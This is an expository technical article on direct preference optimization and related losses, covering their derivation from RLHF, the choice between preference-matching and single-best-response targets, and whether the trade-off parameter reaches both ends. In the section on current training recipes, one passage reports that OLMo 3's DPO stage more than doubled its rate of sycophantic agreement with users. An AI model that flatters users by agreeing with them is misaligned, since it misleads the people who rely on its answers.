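# How DPO-style losses balance a reference model against human preferences, and where they fail

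## Preference pairs, reference models and the DPO family of losses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. The loss measures this change against the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training. Developers want the comparisons to change the model's behaviour while keeping its existing fluency, knowledge and variety, most of which the comparisons don't cover.

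A single number in the loss sets the balance between the reference model and human preferences. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) proved in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that, for DPO and a broad family of related losses, varying this number across its range does not produce the expected shift from a copy of the reference model to a model that answers in proportion to people's preferences. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that such losses cannot improve a model's weak answers without disturbing its good ones. Both proofs depend on the exact form of the losses, which follows from some short algebra.

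### Policies, pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

For any prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π(y|x). Models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is tiny for a paragraph of text, which is one reason the losses below use logarithms.

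The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. Usually it has already been through supervised fine-tuning, where it learned to imitate good example answers, and the trained policy starts as an exact copy of it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for staying near the reference. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. They had no supervised model for one of their dialogue experiments, so they made a reference by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses alone.

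A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses and a label marking which response is preferred. The preferred response is called y_w (for "win") and the rejected one y_l (for "lose"). In the theory, both responses are sampled from the reference model π_ref, and the label comes from a rater picked at random. Raters disagree, so the label favors y1 over y2 with probability p*(y1 ≻ y2|x), the share of raters who would prefer y1.

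The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, ties these shares to a hidden reward r* for each response:

p*(y1 ≻ y2|x) = σ(r*(y1,x) − r*(y2,x)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The odds of preferring y1 are the exponential of the reward gap. Equal rewards therefore give an even split, while a gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the higher-reward response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The model rules out cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Because only gaps matter, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, a property that DPO depends on.

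The last ingredient is a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the reference. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained policy splits it 80 to 20, the divergence is about 0.19. Because the average is over the trained policy's own responses, the divergence increases greatly when the policy produces text that was very improbable under the reference, but only slightly when it stops producing something that the reference produced.

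### The RLHF objective and its minimiser

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model r to the preference pairs, choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most likely under the Bradley-Terry model. They then train the policy to maximise, averaged over prompts,

(expected reward of responses drawn from π) − λ · KL(π‖π_ref)

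Here λ is the positive trade-off parameter. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for it, and the IPO literature uses τ.) A large λ keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets the reward dominate. Because the expectation is over text that the policy itself generates, the second stage needs reinforcement learning, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers have found this stage resource-intensive and often unstable.

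On paper, though, the problem has an exact solution. Fix one prompt x and divide the objective by −λ, which turns the maximum into a minimum. The task is now to minimise

Σ_y π(y|x) ( log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(y,x)/λ )

Since r/λ is the logarithm of exp(r/λ), it can move inside the other logarithm:

Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(y,x)/λ) ) )

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to 1. Call their sum Z(x), and divide by it:

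π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(y,x)/λ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(y,x)/λ)

The quantity to minimise now equals KL(π‖π_r) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π_r. So π_r is the unique minimiser.

The best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives A a probability of 20%, and three people in four prefer A, so under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is log 3, or about 1.10. At λ = 1, the formula triples A's weight relative to B's, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and A's probability becomes 43%. It would be 30% at λ = 2 and 69% at λ = 0.5. A response with probability zero under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

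### From the minimiser to the DPO loss

The formula for π_r is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could conceivably give. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y,x) = λ log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x)

Every reward function thus corresponds to a policy that is optimal for it, and one can read the reward off the policy, except for the term with Z(x). But that term is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of two rewards. Inserting the formula for both responses of a pair makes Z(x) cancel:

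p(y1 ≻ y2|x) = σ( λ log( π(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x) ) − λ log( π(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x) ) )

Nothing on the right-hand side is out of reach now. What remains is to choose the policy that makes the observed labels most likely. With u_w = π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) for the ratio of the preferred response and u_l for that of the rejected one, the DPO loss for a single pair is

−log σ( λ log u_w − λ log u_l )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. There is no separate reward model and no sampling during training. A programmer needs four numbers for each pair, the log-probabilities of both responses under both models, and can compute the reference's two in advance.

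Gradient descent on this loss pushes log π(y_w|x) up and log π(y_l|x) down with a common weight, λσ(λ log u_l − λ log u_w). This weight approaches λ as u_l grows relative to u_w, and approaches zero as u_w grows relative to u_l. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1. Every pair therefore has the same loss, log 2, and the same weight, λ/2, however good the reference already is on that prompt.

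Minimizing the loss gives the same answer in the two-response example. If three quarters of a large group of raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest where σ(λ log u_A − λ log u_B) = 0.75. At λ = 1, the odds of A are then 3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 43%.

The exact equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the policy can be any distribution for each prompt, because the derivation of π_r chose the best distribution separately for each one. Rafailov and colleagues state this condition in their proof as a "general non-parametric policy class". Real networks break it in practice because they share parameters across prompts, have limited capacity, and are trained with early stopping and weight decay. The equivalence also requires the reference model to give every response a positive probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human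 Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO and RLHF share their optimum even when real preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite reward function fits the data best.

DPO caught on because it was simple and did well in early tests. Rafailov and colleagues reported that, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters. They used λ = 0.5 for the summaries and 0.1 by default.

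### IPO, GPO, SLiC and f-DPO

Azar and colleagues proposed the first of the descendants that matter here, identity preference optimization (IPO). Its loss for a single pair is

( log u_w − log u_l − 1/(2λ) )²

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, but the IPO loss is lowest when the gap equals 1/(2λ) and rises beyond that. IPO also uses a different reward, the average probability that a response is preferred to one drawn from the reference model. This reward always lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't require the Bradley-Terry assumption.

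The same λ corresponds to different strengths in the DPO and IPO losses. In the example with A and B, the IPO minimiser at λ = 1 gives A about 24%, while the DPO minimiser gives it 43%.

DPO and IPO differ only in the curve they apply to the gap. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends this observation to a whole family of losses. Fitting a reward to preference pairs is a binary classification problem (which of the two responses won?), and statisticians have many losses for such problems. Generalized preference optimization (GPO) applies any of them, as a function f, to β times the gap. The logistic loss gives DPO. The squared loss, (βd − 1)² for a gap d, gives IPO up to a constant factor, with β = 2λ, where λ is IPO's regularization parameter. Tang and colleagues require that f slope downwards at zero, so that a policy starting from the reference can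 lower its loss by favouring the preferred response. In their experiments, the variants reached similar compromises between performance and distance from the reference, though at rather different values of the trade-off parameter. This is some reason to study the family as a whole and to expect little from changing the curve.

A third classification loss, the hinge, gives a version of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapted to human feedback at about the time DPO appeared. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − λd), falls linearly until the gap d reaches 1/λ and is zero beyond that. According to *3D-Properties* (2024), the original SLiC instead applies the hinge to log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), with no reference model, and adds a separate term that raises the probability of the preferred response. Results about ratios to a reference therefore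 apply to GPO's version of SLiC but do not automatically carry over to the original.

One can also leave the curve alone and change the measure of distance. In *f*-DPO, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, introduced, an f-divergence takes the place of the KL term. An f-divergence is the average of f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from the reference, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. (This f has nothing to do with GPO's.) Maximising reward minus λ times such a divergence leads to

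r(y,x) = λ f′( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant for the prompt

and the constant cancels just as log Z(x) did. With f(u) = u log u the divergence is the ordinary KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, and DPO comes back. The KL divergence with its arguments swapped ("forward" KL) gives f′(u) = −1/u.

The derivation works only if f′ is invertible and undefined at u = 0. The chi-squared divergence fails the second condition because its f′(u) = 2(u − 1) is finite there. The best policy may then give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward no longer holds for those responses. The choice among the divergences that qualify affects both accuracy and variety. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. The usual KL gave an alignment accuracy of 67.2% and the least varied output, while forward KL gave an accuracy of 54.3%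 and the most varied output.

### The ratio-based family

Hu and colleagues gathered all of these into one formula. A ratio-based loss (their own name is QPO, for quasi-convex preference optimization) has the form

ψ( μ(u_w) − μ(u_l), λ )

averaged over preference pairs. The function μ acts on each ratio separately and must be increasing. The function ψ acts on the difference and must be differentiable and quasi-convex, which means that it has a single valley: moving away from the minimum in either direction, it never comes down again. The minimum may lie at infinity, as it does for DPO. With d for the difference μ(u_w) − μ(u_l), the members are these:

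| Loss | μ(u) | ψ(d, λ) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log u | log(1 + exp(−λd)) |
| IPO | log u | (d − 1/(2λ))² |
| GPO | log u | f(λd), with f convex and f′(0) < 0 |
| SLiC, in GPO's version | log u | max(0, 1 − λd) |
| f-DPO | f′(u) | log(1 + exp(−λd)) |

SLiC's hinge loss is not differentiable at its corner, d = 1/λ, so strictly speaking it belongs to the family only if the corner is smoothed. The family also includes losses not listed here, because membership depends on the shape of the final loss, not on how it was derived. For example, the chi-squared function μ(u) = 2(u − 1) is increasing and so gives a member of the family, even though the derivation of f-DPO from RLHF does not apply to it.

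We can check whether a new loss belongs to the family by writing it out for one pair. It belongs if the policy's probabilities appear only inside u_w and u_l, and these enter only through a difference of the kind above. A loss with a separate term in log π(y_w|x) is excluded, as is one without a reference model.

### DPO in current training recipes

Reinforcement learning has taken over much of the later training of language models, especially for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Published recipes still include DPO, generally as a middle stage. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of modern post-training. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) describes training a small model with a long stage of distillation, in which it learns from a stronger model,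 then a short DPO run, then reinforcement learning interleaved with brief supervised stages.

The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 follow the same order, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). OLMo 3 shows how far preference pairs in practice can depart from those in the theory. For 125,000 of its pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. No rater compared the two texts, and neither came from the reference policy. In place of human preferences, such a dataset uses the rule of thumb that larger models write better answers. As a side effect of the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled, and the later reinforcement learning did not undo the rise.

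### Who raised the question

Xiangkun Hu, Tong He and David Wipf, all then at Amazon Web Services, presented a first version of their paper at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and released a fuller one the same year. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how well DPO approximates RLHF. Hu, He and Wipf instead asked which properties are desirable in any loss that balances a reference model against preferences, and whether the ratio-based losses have them.

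Two papers split the argument. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, AISTATS 2025) takes up the assumption that the policy can be any distribution. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, ICML 2025) keeps the results on the trade-off parameter and on good behaviour, and adds new losses meant to pass the tests that the ratio-based ones fail. All of these tests depend on a target policy, the one that counts as correct when preferences have full weight. The RLHF objective does not supply the target that Hu and colleagues have in mind.

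## Deciding what full weight on preferences should produce

Researchers have proposed two target policies for the case where human preferences have full weight and the reference model has none. Others argue that neither target matters.

### Two possible endpoints

The preference-matching policy, π*, gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

π*(y|x) = exp(r*(y,x)) / Σ_y′ exp(r*(y′,x))

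For any two responses the sum cancels, so the ratio of their probabilities equals the odds with which people prefer one to the other:

p*(y1 ≻ y2|x) = π*(y1|x) / ( π*(y1|x) + π*(y2|x) )

Hu and colleagues call this policy BT-optimal. It is unique, because the preferences determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant cancels. Their 2024 paper had used a looser definition that many policies satisfy, because it only required the response that most people prefer to be the more probable one.

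The single-best-response policy, π^δ, maximises only expected reward. An average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value, so π^δ gives the highest-reward response a probability of 1.

Hu and colleagues test losses on a prompt with three responses, A, B and C. People prefer A to B in two comparisons out of three, A to C in six out of seven, and B to C in three out of four. Setting C's reward to zero gives A a reward of log 6 (about 1.79) and B a reward of log 3 (about 1.10). The reference model gives A and B equal probability, and it produces C twice as often as π* does.

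| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| π* | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 55% |
| π^δ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 64% |

The last column shows how often people would prefer the policy's response to one drawn from the reference, with identical responses counted as half a win. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no policy can beat π^δ on this measure, because a higher reward always means a better chance of winning. Anyone who judges losses by win rate alone is therefore implicitly treating π^δ as the ideal policy.

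### Diversity and minority tastes

Hu and colleagues argue for π* with a hypothetical prompt that has two good responses and one bad one. People like the good ones almost equally but very slightly prefer one. π* produces both good responses about equally often and avoids the bad one, whereas π^δ always produces the slight favourite, losing all variety over a difference that hardly anyone would notice.

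Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a similar case, in which 51% of raters prefer one response and maximising the reward produces a model that never gives the response the other 49% prefer. They are concerned with decisions that people base on a model's answers. For example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and it can't learn this from a model that always names the majority's favourite. They also cite earlier measurements in which language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

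Their remedy, preference matching RLHF, changes the training objective so that π* becomes its optimum. They add to the reward some function R of the response's own probability, and ask which R will do. For responses with rewards r_i and probabilities π_i, the objective is Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i)), and at the optimum

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = a constant

If the optimum is π*, then r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting gives (πR)′ = −log π + a constant, and integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π over a policy's responses is its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. So the objective is expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of 1 on the entropy and no reference model.

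The usual KL penalty doesn't have this form unless λ = 1 and the reference is uniform. In the example with A, B and C, the RLHF minimiser at λ = 1 is about (0.63, 0.32, 0.05). A and B are in the right proportion, 2 to 1, because the reference gives them equal probability. But A is 12 times as probable as C instead of 6 times, because the reference makes A twice as probable as C. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias and show that it remains with a perfect reward model and when any other f-divergence replaces the KL term.

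In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the reference model gives one of two responses nearly all of their joint probability, and the trained policy does the same almost regardless of what people prefer. Minority preferences can therefore disappear either because the reward is maximised too hard, as with π^δ, or because the reference model never produced responses that reflected them.

### Prompts with a best answer

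Now suppose the prompt is an arithmetic question, A is correct, and B and C win some comparisons because raters make mistakes. π* then gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, which is undesirable. Xiao and colleagues exclude such prompts by asking for preference matching only where there is no single correct answer and the response depends on opinion or taste.

The exemption is hard to apply because a label records a choice but not the reason for it. If raters choose A over B two to one, a third of people may really like B better, or everyone may slightly prefer A on reflection while hurried raters pick the wrong one a third of the time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, report that annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in one early RLHF project and 72% in another. Some of that disagreement must be noise, and π*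 reproduces it just as closely as it reproduces real differences in taste.

Even real differences of taste don't show that π* is the right target. Suppose two thirds of users prefer A, one third prefer B, and each user reads only one answer. A model that always gives A pleases two thirds of them. A model that gives A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time pleases only 4/9 + 1/9, or about 56%. Matching the vote shares helps when people see several answers, or when they take the model's answers to reflect what people think.

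Diversity can also be useful where a best answer exists. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the best output, but note that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty. They add that a model's single most probable output is often poor, and that methods which draw on the whole distribution do better, such as sampling several chains of reasoning and comparing their answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers: models often solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer when allowed many attempts. A developer who can check answers therefore has reason to keep some variety even in mathematics. That reason doesn't favour π* in particular, because solving problems doesn't require the variety to match raters' vote shares.

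### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues reject the choice between endpoints. They treat RLHF as Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution and multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it fits new evidence. Here the reference model is the prior and exp(r/λ) is the evidence. The rescaled product, or posterior, is exactly the minimiser π_r of the RLHF objective, and training with a KL penalty approximates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses this reading and proves the equivalence again for its work on black-box agents.

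In the three-response example at λ = 1, the prior odds of A over C are 2 to 1, the evidence multiplies them by 6, and the posterior odds are 12 to 1. On this view, what Xiao and colleagues call a bias is a correct update. Letting λ go to zero would treat finite evidence as infinitely strong, so there is no reason to care where the policy ends up in that limit.

The view fits some tasks well. Korbak and colleagues mention a dialogue system that must never swear but may otherwise behave normally. The evidence is then 0 for responses with swear words and 1 for all others. Multiplying the reference model's probabilities by this evidence removes the swearing and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses. Neither π* nor π^δ is what the developer wants here.

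The Bayesian interpretation is less convincing for graded preferences. Someone still has to choose λ, and Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers little guidance on such settings. A prior and the evidence should also be separate sources of information. The reference model has already learned from text people wrote and answers they selected, so multiplying it by their preferences may count the same information twice. The equivalence also applies to training that has converged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the policy has moved a set distance.

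With the right reward, the formula for the posterior can also justify any target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward that is positive for outputs to which the reference gives too little probability and negative for those to which it gives too much. With this reward, KL-regularised training reaches the desired distribution exactly. Reaching π* in the three-response example with λ = 1 would require rewards of log(0.6/0.4), log(0.3/0.4) and log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.41, −0.29 and −0.69. Preference labels yield different rewards. They imply a gap of 1.10 between B and C, but the gap here is 0.41 because the reference already gives B twice the probability of C.

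### Is the KL-regularised target too narrow?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) accept that training with a KL penalty aims at the posterior, but object to it as a target. Models often lose variety during reinforcement learning, which researchers call mode collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* traces this to the target distribution, which puts most of its probability in a few places under common settings such as weak regularisation or equal rewards for all correct answers. Researchers tend to blame the training algorithm instead.

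Both effects follow from the formula for π_r. Suppose people prefer one response to another 51 to 49, a reward gap of 0.04, and the reference produces the two equally often. The target splits 60 to 40 at λ = 0.1 and 98 to 2 at λ = 0.01, so under weak regularisation it almost always produces a response that people only barely prefer. When two responses have equal rewards, the factor exp(r/λ) is the same for both, and the target keeps the reference's ratio between them. If the reference gives one correct solution 100 times as often as another, so does the target at every value of λ.

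*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives a nonzero probability to every response to which the reference does. This appears to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but it is compatible with the 98 to 2 split. A nonzero probability can be as small as one in a billion, in which case users would almost never see the response.

As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which rescales the rewards so that the target covers all the high-reward regions. According to the 2026 version of their paper, this improved diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. The policy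 is then trained to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and the KL term only moves it between that behaviour and the reference. This is close to what Hu and colleagues ask for, except that they use the exponential of the reward.

### Preference matching over real text

With three possible responses, π* is easy to define and is a reasonable target. But a language model can produce any string of tokens, and the same definition gives absurd results over that space.

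The vocabulary of OPT-1.3B, a small model that Xiao and colleagues used, has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If rewards are bounded, each bad string keeps a little weight, and together the bad strings can outweigh the sensible ones. Suppose that the prompt with responses A, B and C also has ten million nonsense responses, each of which would lose to A in 9,999 comparisons out of 10,000. Their combined weight is about 600 times that of A, B and C together, so π* would produce a sensible answer less than 0.2% of the time.

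Larger rewards for good text would solve this in theory, but they would have to be larger than preference labels can realistically measure. If nonsense outnumbers sense by 10^100 to 1, the reward gap has to exceed 230 for sensible text to get even half of the probability. At a gap of 10, 99.995% of raters already prefer the sensible text, so distinguishing that gap from one of 230 would take an unrealistic number of labels.

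Xiao and colleagues ran into the problem when they trained models with preference matching RLHF. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 with the ordinary KL penalty, and no longer wrote natural sentences. The larger Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 7.15, against 5.48 with the penalty. They suggest this may have happened because there are so many meaningless strings and the reward model had never learned to score them. The result for Llama may be milder simply because training starts from a fluent model and stopped far short of the true optimum.

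A second obstacle is that a response's probability shrinks quickly with length. If people prefer one response to another 2 to 1, π* must give it exactly twice the probability. But if two responses have 100 and 120 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of one half, the shorter response is about a million times as probable. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model, one response very often had almost all of the pair's total. The reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more even. To match them, training would have to change the relative probabilities of ordinary texts by enormous factors, for reasons unrelated to their content.

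Exact matching also wouldn't give the restaurant chain what it wanted, because many different strings can express the same opinion. If there are a thousand ways to recommend the vegan dish and ten to recommend the meat, and raters like all of them equally, π* recommends the vegan dish 99% of the time. The model would match the vote shares for opinions only if something corrected for the number of phrasings.

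Xiao and colleagues address the counting problem with a conditional variant. It applies preference matching only to responses whose probability under the reference is at least some threshold α, and the ordinary KL penalty with λ = 1 to the rest. At the optimum, responses that meet the threshold have weight exp(r), and the others have weight π_ref·exp(r). With α = 0.3 in the three-response example, A and B meet the threshold and C doesn't, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 × 0.1, and the policy is about (0.65, 0.33, 0.02). They prove that the match among the responses that meet the threshold is exact for any α. Gibberish stays rare because its weight is multiplied by its very low probability under the reference.

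So the reference is still needed, as a filter on which responses compete. Hu and colleagues need a similar filter. Their 2024 definition covers only pairs that the reference can produce, but a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, so this excludes very little unless "can produce" means "is at all likely to produce". A policy independent of the reference is probably not a coherent goal for open-ended text. A more modest goal is to match preferences among the responses that a competent model would plausibly give.

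The experiments partly support the variant. Xiao and colleagues measured the mismatch as the KL divergence between the preference within a pair implied by the trained model's probabilities and the reward model's preference. On Llama-2-7B it fell from 2.23 with the ordinary penalty to 1.57 with α = 0.3, and on OPT-1.3B from 1.16 to 0.68 at the best setting. A value of 1.57 is still large, about what results when the trained model gives a 100% chance to a response that the reward model gives 21%. The average Llama response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to protect diversity. Xiao and colleagues concede that their test for natural text is somewhat arbitrary.

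The thresholds are also puzzling if they apply to whole responses. The experiments used values of α from 0.1 to 0.5, but at most ten responses to a prompt can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and a 100-token response will almost never reach it. Since the choice of α clearly affected the results, the code presumably applies it token by token. The proof is about whole responses, so it does not directly cover the experiments.

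### What to settle before choosing a loss

The best endpoint depends first on the kind of task. For factual questions, mathematics and code, π^δ is better, as long as the policy keeps enough variety to make repeated attempts useful. For requests that depend on taste or opinion, π* restricted to plausible responses is more suitable. For removing one behaviour, such as swearing, while keeping the rest, the product of reference and evidence fits best. Preference datasets often mix all of these, so a developer may need to sort the prompts before choosing an endpoint.

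A developer also has to decide whose preferences count. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2022 that most RLHF studies recruited raters only from the United States, or from there and Southeast Asia. If a broader pool would split 55 to 45 between A and B instead of 67 to 33, π^δ does not change, but the odds of A over B under π* fall from 2 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. A developer aiming for π* therefore needs raters who represent the users, while π^δ requires only that the raters' majority choice match the users'.

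How much diversity to keep depends on how people will use the model. A product that shows one answer gains little from π*, whereas one that offers several drafts or simulates survey responses gains a lot. When in doubt, training for too much variety is safer than training for too little. A developer can later make a varied model's output less diverse by sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the more probable tokens, but no sampling method can recover responses to which the model now gives almost no probability.

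Some of the uncertainty about labels is easy to reduce. Showing a rater the same pair twice, some days apart, gives an estimate of how much disagreement is noise. If raters often change their answers, the vote shares understate how much better the preferred response is, and π* would produce the worse one too often.

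## Testing whether the trade-off parameter reaches both ends

Once a developer has chosen an endpoint, they can check whether a loss reaches it. Hu and colleagues state two criteria. Let λ run from a lower limit to an upper limit, which for DPO and IPO are zero and infinity. A loss meets the strong interpolation criterion if its minimiser approaches π* at the lower limit, approaches π_ref at the upper limit, and interpolates between the two for all other values. The weak interpolation criterion is the same, except that π^δ replaces π*. No loss can meet both unless π* gives one response all the probability.

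The minimiser here is the policy with the lowest expected loss, assuming that the policy can be any distribution and that there are enough labels to determine the true preference probabilities. The criteria therefore apply to this policy, which a particular training run may not reach.

### The path of the DPO minimiser

With enough labels, the DPO minimiser is the RLHF optimum for the true rewards r*, which is proportional to π_ref·exp(r*/λ). Since π* is proportional to exp(r*), we can write this as

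π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · π*(y|x)^(1/λ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For any two responses, the odds under the minimiser are the reference's odds times the human odds raised to the power 1/λ. In the running example, people prefer A to C six to one and the reference makes A twice as probable as C, so the minimiser's odds of A over C are 2 × 6^(1/λ).

The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C for several values of λ. It includes IPO, which the next subsection explains.

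| λ | DPO minimiser | IPO minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ (π_ref) | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.37, 0.11 | 0.43, 0.40, 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.63, 0.32, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.39, 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.51, 0.37, 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.82, 0.17, 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 |

As λ falls, the DPO minimiser moves from the reference to π^δ, passing near π* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). It is closest to π* at about λ = 1.2, where it is (0.598, 0.335, 0.067). It never equals π*, because the odds between each pair of responses match those under π* at a different λ: 1 for A and B, about 1.6 for A and C, and about 2.7 for B and C.

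Developers mostly use values far beyond this region. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual values of λ for RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1. The paper derives the same formula for two responses and applies it to a case in which 80% of people prefer one of them. At λ = 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10 to 1, so if the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the minimiser produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Trained models are usually less extreme because training stops well before reaching the minimiser.

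If every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, DPO meets the weak criterion but not the strong one. This is Hu and colleagues' first result on interpolation (Proposition 3.4 in their 2025 paper). It follows from the formula, and the proof has three steps.

1. If no preference is unanimous, all the odds are finite, so finite rewards r* exist and the formula holds.
2. As λ grows, 1/λ goes to zero. Any finite odds raised to the power zero are 1, so only the reference's odds remain and the minimiser approaches π_ref.
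3. As λ shrinks, 1/λ grows without limit. The odds of the best response over any other exceed 1, so their power grows without limit too, and the best response takes all the probability.

If everyone prefers A to B, no finite reward gap fits the data, and the DPO loss keeps falling as A's share of the probability approaches 100%. This happens at every value of the trade-off parameter λ, so the reference model has no influence on the result. In datasets with a single label per pair, every pair has this problem.

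There are two smaller gaps. First, the third step assumes a single best response. If two responses tie for the highest reward, the limit divides the probability between them in the reference's proportions. Second, the criteria don't define "interpolates", which can't mean that each response's probability stays between its values at the two ends. With a reference of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), for example, B's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.43 at λ = 1 as λ decreases, then falls to zero. A response gains probability while its reward is above the policy's average, so a response with a middling reward can gain first and lose later. The average reward itself never falls as λ decreases.

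### IPO and its bounded reward

The IPO minimiser has the same form, π_ref·exp(r/λ), but r is the average probability that a response beats an opponent. Take opponents from π_ref and count a response against itself as half a win. For A this gives

0.4 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 6/7 ≈ 0.64

and the same sum gives about 0.48 for B and 0.26 for C. The gap between A and B is 0.155, compared with 0.69 under the Bradley-Terry rewards, so IPO needs a smaller λ to move the policy equally far. In this example it follows almost the same path as DPO at between a quarter and a fifth of the λ. At λ = 0.25 it is at (0.607, 0.327, 0.066), very close to DPO's nearest approach to π*, and it then continues to π^δ as well.

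IPO meets the weak criterion without any condition on the preference probabilities (Proposition 3.5). Its reward is an average of probabilities, so it stays between 0 and 1 even when people are unanimous. The gaps between rewards are therefore finite, and dividing them by λ makes them vanish as λ grows and increase without limit as λ approaches 0. At that second end, the response with the highest r* wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a higher r* is more likely to be preferred in every comparison, so it has a higher IPO reward whichever responses it is compared with.

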